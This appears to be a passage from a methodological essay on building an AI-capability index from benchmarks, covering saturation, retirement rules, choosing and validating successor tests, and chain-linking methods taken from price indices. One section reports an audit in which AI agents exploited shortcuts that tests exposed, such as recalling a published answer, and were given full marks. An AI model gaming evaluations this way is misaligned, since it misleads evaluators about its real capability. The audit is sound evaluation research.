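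Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model is certain to solve 160 of 200 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its expected score is 90 percent, but all the information comes from the 40 hard questions, so the standard error is 0.32, well above the table's 0.24. The builder could then drop the 160 easy questions without losing precision at the frontier.

Like a fixed score cutoff, the formula $p(1-p)$ is unreliable when the answer key contains errors. If those errors limit a perfect model to 88 percent, the formula gives 0.106 units of information per question, more than the 0.09 at a score of 90 percent, even though the test can't measure any further improvement. Because the formula is symmetric, a replacement benchmark on which the best model scores 10 percent provides as little information as an old one on which it scores 90 percent.

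A builder could also let a benchmark's weight shrink as it loses the power to separate models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates each weight by multiplying three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how well the benchmark discriminates between models, how many models have attempted it, and how recent those models are. A benchmark that scores 0.9 for discrimination but 0.2 and 0.3 on the other two gets a weight of only 0.054. The weights for each period use only the models available by then, so a benchmark that once discriminated well still influences the early part of the series. This method avoids an abrupt retirement, but every change of weights changes the basket, so the builder has to link the series far more often.

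*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines discrimination, resistance to saturation and impact into one score. Benchmarks considered saturated averaged 0.225, and those still common in reports on frontier models averaged 0.605. This is a fairly easy test, because most measures would separate GSM8K from the benchmarks that developers still use. It is harder for an index builder to decide whether to retire the benchmarks in between.

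### A forecast

These rules can all take effect after a benchmark is already saturated, whereas a forecast gives the builder time to find a replacement. One self-published analysis from 2026 uses item response theory to put models and benchmarks on a common scale, then estimates from the recent rate of progress when the best models will pass 90 percent on each test. It proposes three rules: replace a test when the best models are likely to pass 90 percent on it within six months, keep at least three tests whose difficulty is above the best models' ability, and let no test supply more than 40 percent of the measurement.

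Under the six-month rule, the score at which a test is due for replacement depends on how fast the best model improves. If the model's ability grows by 1.2 log-odds units a year, its score rises from 83 to 90 percent in six months, so the test is due for replacement at 83 percent. If ability grows by 0.7 units a year, the test is due at 86 percent. The two growth rates used in the analysis differ by about the same factor as these, so even an index builder who accepts the method gets a range of dates.

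Sudden jumps are a bigger problem. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 4 percent to 52.9 percent in about a year. At 1.2 log-odds units a year, it would have reached only 12 percent. A forecast can also give a date for passing 90 percent on a test whose answer key makes that score impossible.

The other two rules protect the index when such forecasts fail, because they keep other useful tests in the basket. In the earlier basket of three tests, the model scored 98 percent on A, 70 percent on B and 30 percent on C. If the tests are equally long, A supplies under 5 percent of the information despite having a third of the weight, while B and C supply about 48 percent each. If "measurement" means information, B and C both exceed the 40 percent limit. In item response theory, a test is harder than a model if the model is likely to solve less than half of it, so only C would count towards the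 minimum of three hard tests. The basket would need at least two more, even though B and C are far from saturated.

### Getting more from a saturated benchmark

A benchmark may not need to be retired if it can provide more information than its solve rate. When a model solves a task, it also leaves a transcript of its reasoning, messages and tool use, and two models with the same score may have worked very differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether these transcripts can predict performance on harder tasks.

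The researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They treated a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. For each new model, they tried to predict its ability on the remaining, harder questions using only transcripts of its correct answers to saturated questions. The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI judge compares two models' transcripts to judge which model seems more capable. The researchers then used earlier models of known ability to convert these comparisons into an ability estimate.

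Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Scoring transcripts individually, or using features such as their length and style, gave errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none of these methods was significantly better than the baseline.

However, the baseline was weak. All the models had perfect scores on the saturated questions, so the baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. This estimate tends to be too low because new models are usually better than old ones. An index builder with no other evidence would at least add a typical half-year of progress, and transcripts probably improve on that estimate by less than 5.3-fold.

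The gain was statistically significant only in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. When the researchers repeated the exercise over earlier periods in mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten cases.

The method failed worst in early 2025 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It underestimated their ability in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra length explained only part of the error. An index is most useful when progress departs from its earlier trend, and a transcript-based index would have missed much of this jump.

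Another limit is that companies often withhold their models' full reasoning, and hiding it raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding with the reasoning hidden. Transcripts could help to cover a few months while a replacement is being prepared, at least for coding and cybersecurity, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them for years.

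Stricter scoring is another way to get more information from easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models solved 96 to 98 percent on a single try. When a model had to succeed on every repeat and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the limit of what a model can do and hide what it does reliably.

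Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model with a 97 percent chance of answering correctly has only an 88.5 percent chance of getting four independent answers right. Strict scoring widens the gap between the best and the fifth model from about 2 points to 12, but it also cuts the number of scored units from 544 prompts to 136 families, which makes each score noisier. On a rough calculation, the gap grows from 1.9 standard errors to 2.9, so strict scoring does improve the separation, but by much less than the change in points suggests.

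It is also unclear how far the result applies to older benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so they selected for unreliability. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is little evidence about a text benchmark such as GSM8K. The builder would also still have to link the series after rescoring an old benchmark. If a component falls from 97 to 86 because the scoring rule has changed, the index needs the same adjustment as it would for a new test.

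Ulurmak and Kurban note that a saturated benchmark may still serve as a coarse filter even when it can't rank the leading models. MMLU, for example, can still distinguish a weak small model from a strong one, so a builder could drop it from an index of frontier progress but keep it for screening.

### Too early or too late

Retiring a benchmark too late flattens the index. Akhtar and colleagues warn that it can do more serious harm when the saturated benchmark is also a poor test, because high scores can create false confidence that a question about AI capabilities is settled, and the benchmark lists regulators rely on are often slow to change.

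Developers can also stop publishing scores on a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models had no published MMLU or MATH-500 score. A retirement trigger based on the top five scores then depends on old models. Missing scores do not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering result.

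Retiring a benchmark early does the most harm when its scores have stagnated without saturating, because a sudden rise after every model had been stuck is strong evidence of a new capability.

Retiring a benchmark too late or too early does less harm if the builder starts running it alongside its likely successor well before a decision is due. If the benchmark was retired too late, the builder can use the successor's existing scores to recalculate the index for the flat months. If it was retired too early, the builder can bring it back without a gap in its record. The extra testing costs little for a multiple-choice exam but can be expensive for long agent tasks.

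This suggests using different triggers for testing a successor and for removing the old benchmark. A forecast is accurate enough for deciding when to start testing a successor, because starting a few months early does little harm. Removal should require stronger evidence. The gap between the leaders should be small enough to be due to chance at two successive reviews, and the best score should be close to a ceiling that an audit of the answer key has confirmed. Under that rule, MATH-500, with leading scores of 98 to 99 percent, would probably be removed at the second review, while LiveBench would stay unless an audit found that its real ceiling was near 79.

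## What should replace it, and who should check the replacement?

Barr's replacement rule covers novelty, independent validation and relevance to real work. It leaves out room for scores to move and enough precision to detect the movement, which an index needs at least as much. Judging transcripts of solved tasks can't put off choosing a replacement for long either. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, this method no longer beat the baseline in mathematics when a question counted as saturated only if the eight strongest earlier models had solved it, instead of the strongest three.

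### Headroom and the floor

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the third in its series of reasoning tests. In the first two, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to apply the rule that connects them. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in a small turn-based game without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports launch scores of 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 percent for Grok 4.20. It puts humans at 100 percent, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

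This benchmark's scores can hardly rank the four models, although more than 99 points of headroom may make it look like an ideal replacement. To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the opening level of a five-level game counts for a fifteenth of the game's score. Commercial models play 55 games, so finishing one opening level at human speed adds 0.12 points to the total, which is more than Opus's lead over Gemini. In March, Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026), a news digest, reported scores of 0.37 for Gemini, 0.26 for GPT and 0.25 for Opus, so Opus went from third to first within about a month.

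The models scored near zero until at least May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard test conditions and 99.9 percent under conditions that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. If ARC-AGI-3 had replaced benchmark A in the earlier three-benchmark basket, it would have added almost nothing to the index for half a year and then 21 or 33 points with a single model, depending on the test conditions. The foundation considers Astra a real leap, and it may well be one, but an index can't measure the size of a leap using a test on which scores rise from near zero to most or all of the maximum with one model.

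A pilot run would catch this problem. A workable requirement is that the best current model solves between 20 and 60 percent of the tasks and the fifth-best scores clearly above chance. At a 20 percent solve rate, a question still provides 64 percent of its maximum information about ability, compared with less than 2 percent at a 0.4 percent solve rate.

A new test may saturate soon even if its starting scores leave plenty of room for improvement. If ability grows by 1.2 log-odds units a year, the faster of the two rates in the earlier forecasting example, scores rise from 40 to 90 percent in about 2.2 years. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored about 40 percent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath and 53 percent on ARC-AGI-2, Barr's two planned successors. About nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. On ARC-AGI-2, Google's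 *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6 percent for that model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a competition entry reached 91.25 percent by December. Both tests were nearly saturated within a year of the scores that had made them look promising.

Epoch AI's benchmark developers favour tests whose difficulty they can raise. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The programs range from trivial utilities to about 100,000 lines of code, and the format could extend to the largest software projects. Models still mastered many of the early tasks before the release. Adamczewski's colleague Greg Burnham recommends releasing a small sample of hard tasks first and abandoning the project if models solve them, which saves money. A builder who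 later adds a harder tier has changed the benchmark and has to link it like any other replacement.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

A new benchmark can differ from an old one in its questions, its format, the structure of its problems or the skill it tests, and each kind of difference needs a different check.

| What is new | Example | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Paraphrases of old questions | Compare the same models on both versions |
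| Format | Ten answer options instead of four | Rerun old questions in the new format |
| Structure | ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grids of ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules | See whether one method of solution works on both |
| Skill | ARC-AGI-3, which adds exploration and finding the goal | Correlate the scores with the rest of the basket |

New items alone give limited protection. The foundation kept the scored tasks of its first two tests private, but they were similar to the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the number code that ARC tasks use for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This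 is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but much weaker evidence of how much it raised the score, because the public tasks had been online for years.

For the third test, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. It also counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each take 100 lines to solve would fail this check if a single 100-line program could solve both. A builder could use the same check on other tasks that programs can solve, though not on exam questions.

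A builder can check whether a candidate tests a new skill by running the same models on it and on the index's existing benchmarks, then seeing how closely the results agree. The comparison figure has to exclude the candidate's own scores, so *Benchmark Health Index* calculates each model's standing from all the other benchmarks. A low correlation may mean that the candidate tests a new skill, but it may also be due to noise. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, but chance accounts for 10 percent of the variation in one set of scores and 60 percent in the other. Their expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$, so a builder could mistake a short, badly made test for a test of a new skill.

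*BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent signals a benchmark's tasks provide. BigCodeBench, a programming test, had about 29, while BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, had 1.5. When the researchers cut the benchmarks to the same number of tasks and models, BigCodeBench's figure fell to 19.7, but the order of the benchmarks did not change. An index builder can therefore use these estimates to compare candidate benchmarks run on the same group of models, but a fixed minimum number of signals would mean different things for different groups.

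### Scores on successor benchmarks

In the 2026 workshop paper *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul predicts that models will keep their ranking when only the wording of a test changes, and that their scores will collapse when the structure changes. The prediction about wording held up well across 264,761 paraphrased questions. The rank correlation stayed above 0.9, so roughly 95 percent or more of model pairs kept their order. Two models that both scored 100 percent on the original questions still differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrase.

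The evidence on structure is two pairs of scores, with no model named for either in the abstract. Barr's figures add a third pair, from a single model.

| Old test to new test | Old score | New score | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 (Paul) | 84.6 | 0.37 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified to Pro (Paul) | 93.9 | 77.8 | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Verified to Pro (Barr) | 80.0 | 55.6 | Yes, GPT-5.2 |

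The 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is the score of Gemini 3 Deep Think, an extended-reasoning mode, while the 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is the March launch figure for Gemini Pro. The units also differ, since ARC-AGI-2 counts the share of tasks solved and ARC-AGI-3 squares the model's efficiency relative to people. A matched comparison would almost certainly have shown a steep fall too, because the leading models all scored half a percent or less on ARC-AGI-3 that spring, but the 84-point drop doesn't measure the size of that fall. The low scores also didn't last, as Astra's scores in September showed.

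The SWE-bench pairs are more useful to an index builder. From Verified to Pro, the score fell by about 1.5 log-odds units in Paul's pair and 1.2 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 lost more percentage points (24 against 16). If Paul's two scores come from the same model, the similar drops in log-odds suggest that Pro is mainly a harder version of Verified. Paul also found that the models ranked in the same order on both, which fits this reading.

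### Correlation with real work

Almost any two measures of AI will correlate over a period in which models improve. Suppose benchmark scores and performance at some job each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's release date and are otherwise unrelated. They will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with each other. A builder can remove the shared trend with a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy \cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xt}^2)(1 - r_{yt}^2)}}$$

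Here $x$ is the benchmark score, $y$ is job performance and $t$ is the release date. A correlation of 0.85 then falls to (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21.

With only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. Using only models released in the same few months avoids the time trend, but it leaves fewer models, and they vary less. A serious test probably needs at least 20 models and graders who don't know which model did the work.

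The builder also has to decide which work counts, because a candidate could agree well with one benchmark of paid work and poorly with another. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, a model gets all the necessary documents and usually returns a single file. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, many with visual or multimedia output, and human graders judge whether the client would have accepted the result. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated and the Remote Labor Index as far from it.

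The two Epoch researchers also disagree about how much to expect from such correlations. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve GPQA-style science questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than those that followed when models scored 50 percent. He suspects that something about long, messy jobs is hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham thinks people infer too much, and that a high GPQA score supports only the claim that a model can answer self-contained science questions, which is all GPQA tested. Adamczewski's worry is more pressing for an index that feeds into estimates of company value, as Barr's does, because such an index is useful only if people can infer from it what models can do outside the tests.

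### Precision

Ulurmak and Kurban report that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A builder can often work out the uncertainty from the number of tasks. If two models solve about 50 percent of tasks and differ by 3 points, telling them apart takes about 2,100 pass-or-fail tasks, or fewer if the builder compares the models task by task. With 55 tasks, they would have to differ by about 19 points.

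Grading errors compress the range of scores. If a grader misjudges 5 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones, a perfect model scores 95 and a model that solves nothing scores 5, so every true difference between models shrinks by a tenth. Two such graders with independent errors would agree on 90.5 percent of answers, so graders can have an agreement rate that sounds high and still compress scores noticeably. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that the graders share, which is a particular risk when two AI graders come from the same developer.

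Even if an audit of 200 randomly chosen questions finds no mistakes in the answer key, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Errors at that rate matter little while the best model scores 40 percent, but they become important once scores reach the high nineties.

### Which designs last

Akhtar and colleagues used a regression to test which properties of their 60 benchmarks were associated with saturation. They included benchmark age, number of test items, popularity, public or private access, answer format, use of templates, languages, method of curation and known defects. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The regression accounts for 88 percent of the variation, but this may partly reflect overfitting because it includes so many properties and so few benchmarks.

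The effect of test size is partly built into the measure, because the saturation index depends on the number of questions. In the earlier example, the top five models scored between 90 and 94 percent on 198 questions, for an index of 0.86. With a hundred times as many questions and the same scores, the index would be 0.21. Large tests are still worth building, but the regression can't show that they keep models away from the ceiling for longer.

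Private test sets showed no measurable benefit, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Nearly half of the sample was saturated, so even if all four private benchmarks had avoided saturation, that result would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The finding is only a reason to be cautious about relying on secrecy.

Expert curation looks more promising. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard among those that resisted saturation despite long exposure. They still call age a confounding factor, so their analysis does not fully support the abstract's claim that expert curation affects resilience. GPQA is an example in favour of expert curation. Its makers paid specialists to review one another's questions and to attempt questions outside their own fields, and Burnham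 estimates that it lasted about two years, through the arrival of reasoning models.

Several other popular remedies worked no better than keeping test data private. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and tests with and without templates did not differ significantly. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to saturate less than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

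### What a second laboratory can check

An independent validator can solve a sample of questions without seeing the answer key, reproduce the published scores, search for leaked answers, and ask who paid for the test and who has seen it.

A score can be hard to repeat because it depends on the model's settings and on the "harness", the software that passes information between the model and the test. Under the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 35.2 percent with its reasoning setting at "none" and 17.5 percent at "low", so more reasoning did not reliably raise the score. The benchmark's paper describes a harness from a team at Duke that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. OpenAI also objected to the settings that the ARC Prize Foundation used for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6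 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that all customers can use but rules out software made for the benchmark. The foundation now publishes results from both its standard harness and the developers' own.

An index builder who collects published scores could easily mix these conditions. In April 2026, when official scores were below 1 percent, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed agents at 12.3 and 43.9 percent on the easier public games. Participants report these scores themselves, and the foundation does not normally verify them. A validator should therefore fix the harness, settings and tasks in advance and use them for every model in the overlap.

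Leakage takes new forms when a model can search the web and open files. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks. For each record, an AI judge checked whether the test had exposed a shortcut, the agent had used it and the grader had given credit for the result. In one task, an agent had to find an efficient method for sorting numbers. The task description identified a published optimum, and the agent reproduced it with no sign that it had searched for a method itself. The grader awarded full marks. The agent may not have broken any rule, but the score measured its recall rather than its ability to discover a method.

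The audit found evidence that shortcuts were exposed and used in 67.0 percent of the records for the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7 percent of the tasks in the AutoLab benchmark. Where Shao and colleagues could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut, the shortcut raised the score by 45 to 100 points on a 100-point scale. These are the paper's headline cases, not averages for all 15 benchmarks, and an AI judge made the first assessment. The records identify the exact step behind each finding, so another laboratory can check the findings. Because the shortcuts show up in what agents do, a validator who reads only the questions and the answer key would miss most of them.

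The validator also needs to check who funded a benchmark and who has access to its problems, as FrontierMath shows. OpenAI funded the benchmark's creation and received most of the problems with their solutions. Epoch AI, which built it, did not disclose the funding until December 2024, the same month OpenAI announced a record score on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. A validator could look for signs of such training by comparing scores on problems the funder has seen with scores on problems held back from it. But with 250 seen problems, 50 unseen ones and scores near 80 percent, a gap of less than about 12 points could be due to chance.

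Complete independence is rare even in research about benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some members of their coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and several researchers behind the audit of agent benchmarks work for Tencent, which develops its own models. Such ties don't invalidate the findings, but an organisation with a model in the index shouldn't be the only one to approve a new component.

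### Answers that experts can barely check

Each generation of hard tests needs scarcer experts and more of their time. For problems that take a specialist days, a second laboratory may be unable to confirm the answer key. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose accepting an answer unless a critic can prove a specific error in it.

In their system, one model writes a question and its own answer. The other models challenge both, and a single successful objection removes the question. If the question survives, another model tries to answer it, and the model that wrote it either accepts the answer or points to an error, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. A panel of AI judges rules on that narrow claim. Human judges decide when the panel is not unanimous, but they never have to understand a whole solution. The researchers then estimate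 how good each model is at answering questions and at writing them. For eight models tested on mathematics, the results were stable and correlated with those of conventional tests.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer no critic has refuted may still be wrong. If all the models make the same mistake, none of them will catch it. Scores also depend on the choice of critics. A stronger critic next year may find errors in answers that passed this year, which would lower an old model's score although the model had not changed. An index builder would have to keep the same critics throughout the overlap or rescore the old answers with the new critics. The method works only where errors leave short, checkable evidence, as they do in mathematics and programming but often don't in law or management.

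Other tests use problems that may be hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. MirrorCode compares a program's output with that of the original program. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions, the mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program that verifies solutions. Experts then need to validate only the checking program, though good problems of this kind are hard to find.

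### Novelty against comparability

The check for distinctness and the case for continuity depend on the same correlation. If scores on the old and new benchmarks correlate at 0.9 after the builder removes the time trend, the old scores account for 81 percent of the variation in the new ones. It is then reasonable to treat both as measures of roughly the same ability, but the new benchmark adds little information. At 0.5, the old scores account for only 25 percent, so the replacement is clearly distinct, but there is much less reason to present its scores as a continuation of the old series.

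It is also not enough for the old and new tests to rank models in the same order. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmark scores can rank models loosely but are poor units for measuring how fast AI is improving. To continue a series, a builder has to know how large a gain on the new test corresponds to a given gain on the old one, which requires models with informative scores on both. GPT-5.2 has such scores on the two versions of SWE-bench. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are harder to link because the leading models of spring 2026 scored at the floor of ARC-AGI-3, and by September Astra scored at the ceiling of that test under one of the two harnesses.

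Even a good match between two tests may not hold for every model. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, argues that a benchmark can support a claim about a capability only for systems it has been validated on, because developers optimise systems in different ways. A model trained heavily on the old format, for example, may do much worse on a successor than its old score predicts. The builder should therefore measure the relation between the two tests on models from several developers.

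Builders can reduce the conflict by treating replacements and additions differently. A replacement should test the same skill with new and harder problems, as SWE-bench Pro does for SWE-bench Verified. When builders add a test of a new skill, such as ARC-AGI-3, they should make it an extra component, announce its weight in advance, and state that the index measures something broader from that date.

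## How does chain-linking join an old basket to a new one?

Statistical offices also have to change baskets, because shops keep dropping some goods and stocking new ones. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) describes Joseph Lowe's detailed 1823 plan to price a fixed list of common goods every year and update the list every five years. The current international standard for a consumer price index (CPI) is the *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) produced with five other organisations. A chapter of practical guidance from the IMF, *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, still recommends new weights at least every five years. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) changes its basket every January.

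### The overlap and the link factor

To keep the index continuous, a statistical office goes through three steps:

1. It measures the old and the new basket over the same period, the overlap window.
2. It divides the old basket's value by the new one's to get the link factor.
3. It multiplies every later value of the new basket by that factor.

If $T$ is the date of the changeover, the link factor $L$ and the linked index $I_t$ are

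$$L = \frac{I^{\text{old}}_T}{I^{\text{new}}_T}, \qquad I_t = L \times I^{\text{new}}_t \quad \text{for } t \ge T .$$

In one example from the IMF chapter, an index of food and soft drink prices stands at 119.88 in December 2017, and the new basket starts at 100 in the same month. The link factor is therefore 1.1988. If the new basket then rises to 102, the linked index also rises by 2 percent, to 122.3. An office that prefers the new scale can instead divide all the old values by 1.1988.

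Chain-linking repeats this at every change of basket and multiplies the factors. In another of the chapter's examples, food prices rise by 8.9, 6.3 and 6.9 percent on three successive annual baskets. The chained index rises from 100 to 100 × 1.089 × 1.063 × 1.069, or 123.7, although no single basket covers all three years.

Publishers of stock indices do the same with a divisor. The index level is the total market value of its companies divided by the divisor. Under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology*, the divisor changes whenever companies join or leave, so that the level stays the same. Suppose the companies are worth 1,000 billion dollars and the divisor is 10 billion, so the level is 100. If a company worth 50 billion replaces one worth 200 billion, the total falls to 850 billion, and a new divisor of 8.5 billion keeps the level at 100. This is the same as keeping the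 old divisor and multiplying the result by a link factor of about 1.18.

The IMF chapter requires an overlap of at least one month but recommends a full year, because some seasonal goods are missing or oddly priced in any single month. A full year also shows whether the two baskets move together. In the chapter's example, both baskets average 100 over 2017, and by December the old one is at 101.0 and the new one at 100.8. The difference is less than 0.2 percent, so the choice of link month matters little.

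### A worked example with benchmarks

Suppose the best model scores 92, 60 and 40 percent on three equally weighted benchmarks, which gives an index of 64. The builder replaces the first benchmark with a harder one, on which the same model scores 20. The new basket averages 40, so the link factor is 64 / 40, or 1.6.

A year later, the best model scores 30 on the new benchmark and 64 and 44 on the other two, so the new basket averages 46. Without a link, the index would appear to fall from 64 to 46. Multiplying the new average by 1.6 gives 73.6, while adding the 24 points lost at the changeover gives 70. Other rules are possible, and all the links in this table give exactly 64 on the day of the changeover.

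| Link | Calculation | Index when the new basket reaches 46 | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 | 100 |
| Additive | 46 + 24 | 70 | 124 |
| Multiplicative | 46 × 1.6 | 73.6 | 160 |
| Multiplicative, using failure rates | 100 − 54 × (36/60) | 67.6 | 100 |
| Constant shift in log-odds | 46 percent, shifted by 0.98 | 69.4 | 100 |

A smooth curve at the join therefore doesn't show whether the builder chose a good rule. Depending on the rule, the same test results raise the index by between 3.6 and 9.6 points over the year.

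The multiplicative link also changes how much a gain on a remaining benchmark adds to the index. Before the changeover, a gain of 3 points on one of the two remaining benchmarks added 1 point. Afterwards it adds 1.6 points, although neither the benchmark nor its weight has changed. If the builder had picked a replacement on which the model scored only 2, the new basket would have averaged 34, the link factor would have been 1.88, and the same gain would have added 1.9 points. A builder can therefore make the index grow faster by choosing harder replacements. With an additive link, a 3-point gain on a remaining benchmark always adds 1 point.

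The IMF chapter's preference for a long overlap is harder to follow here, because a saturated benchmark can hardly rise during it. Suppose the retired benchmark had risen from 92 to 94 over the year. The old basket would then have risen from 64 to 67.3 and the new one from 40 to 46, so the link factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 1.46. Linking at the end of the year gives a published value of 67.3 for that date, while linking at the start gives 73.6. Averaging the factors over the year gives a number in between, but there is no particular reason to think the average is right, since the factor is falling steadily instead of varying around a stable value. The 90-day overlap in Barr's protocol is too short to reveal such a trend.

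Rounding can also distort a link factor. If a builder has published only whole numbers, a 64 may stand for 64.4 and a 40 for 39.6, which would make the true factor 1.63 instead of 1.6. The ONS reports that many published inflation rates changed when it moved a price index from a 1996 base to a 2005 base, because it had calculated the earlier rates from rounded values.

### Leaderboards and frontier series

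Suppose a second model averages 56 on the old basket and 28 on the new one, so its link factor is 2.0. If the builder applies the first model's factor of 1.6 to both, the second model drops from 56 to 44.8 at the changeover, and its distance from the leader grows from 8 points to 19.2.

Giving each model its own factor removes the drop but causes a worse problem later, when models with the same average on the new basket get different index values. If improved versions of both models average 46 on the new basket, the first gets 73.6 and the second gets 92. Additive links produce a smaller error of the same kind, with values of 70 and 74. A model released after the changeover may have no score on the old basket, so the builder can't calculate a factor for it.

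Statistical offices use a separate linking factor for each series. In the IMF chapter's example, the factor is 1.32 for bread and cereals and 1.12 for meat. This works because readers use each series to follow one category over time, not to rank bread against meat by index level. According to the chapter, however, the linked components no longer combine to give the linked total.

A leaderboard should therefore show only unlinked values from the current basket. A frontier series has one value per date, the best available at the time, so one factor is enough to keep it continuous. The builder must calculate that factor from the best value on each basket, even if those values come from different models. Suppose a third model averages 62 on the old basket and 43 on the new one. The best values are then 64 and 43, so the factor is 64/43, or about 1.49. Using the first model's factor of 1.6 would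 make the frontier jump from 64 to 68.8 without any new release.

### Smoothing an unlinked series

Smoothing of the kind Barr uses can hide a missing link by spreading the drop over several quarters. It averages each new raw value with the previous smoothed one. If the raw index falls from 64 to 40 at a changeover and stays there, the smoothed index falls to 52, 46 and then 43 over the first three quarters, and eventually approaches 40.

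The result may be more misleading than a sudden drop, because readers would at least notice from a drop that something had happened to the data. Suppose the new basket improves by 2 points a quarter after the changeover. The unlinked smoothed series then runs 64, 52, 47, 45.5, 45.8, 46.9, which looks like a slump in AI capabilities followed by a slow recovery. If the builder multiplies the raw values by 1.6 before smoothing, the series runs 64, 64, 65.6, 68, 70.8, and the only distortion left is the usual smoothing delay.

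### Chain drift

Chaining can also introduce drift, which von Auer (2024) defines as an overall price change that a chained index shows after all prices and quantities have returned to their starting levels.

*Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) gives an example with two products. The first goes on sale in the second period, and shoppers stock up. The second always costs 1 and sells 100 units.

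| Period | Price of product 1 | Units of product 1 sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 |
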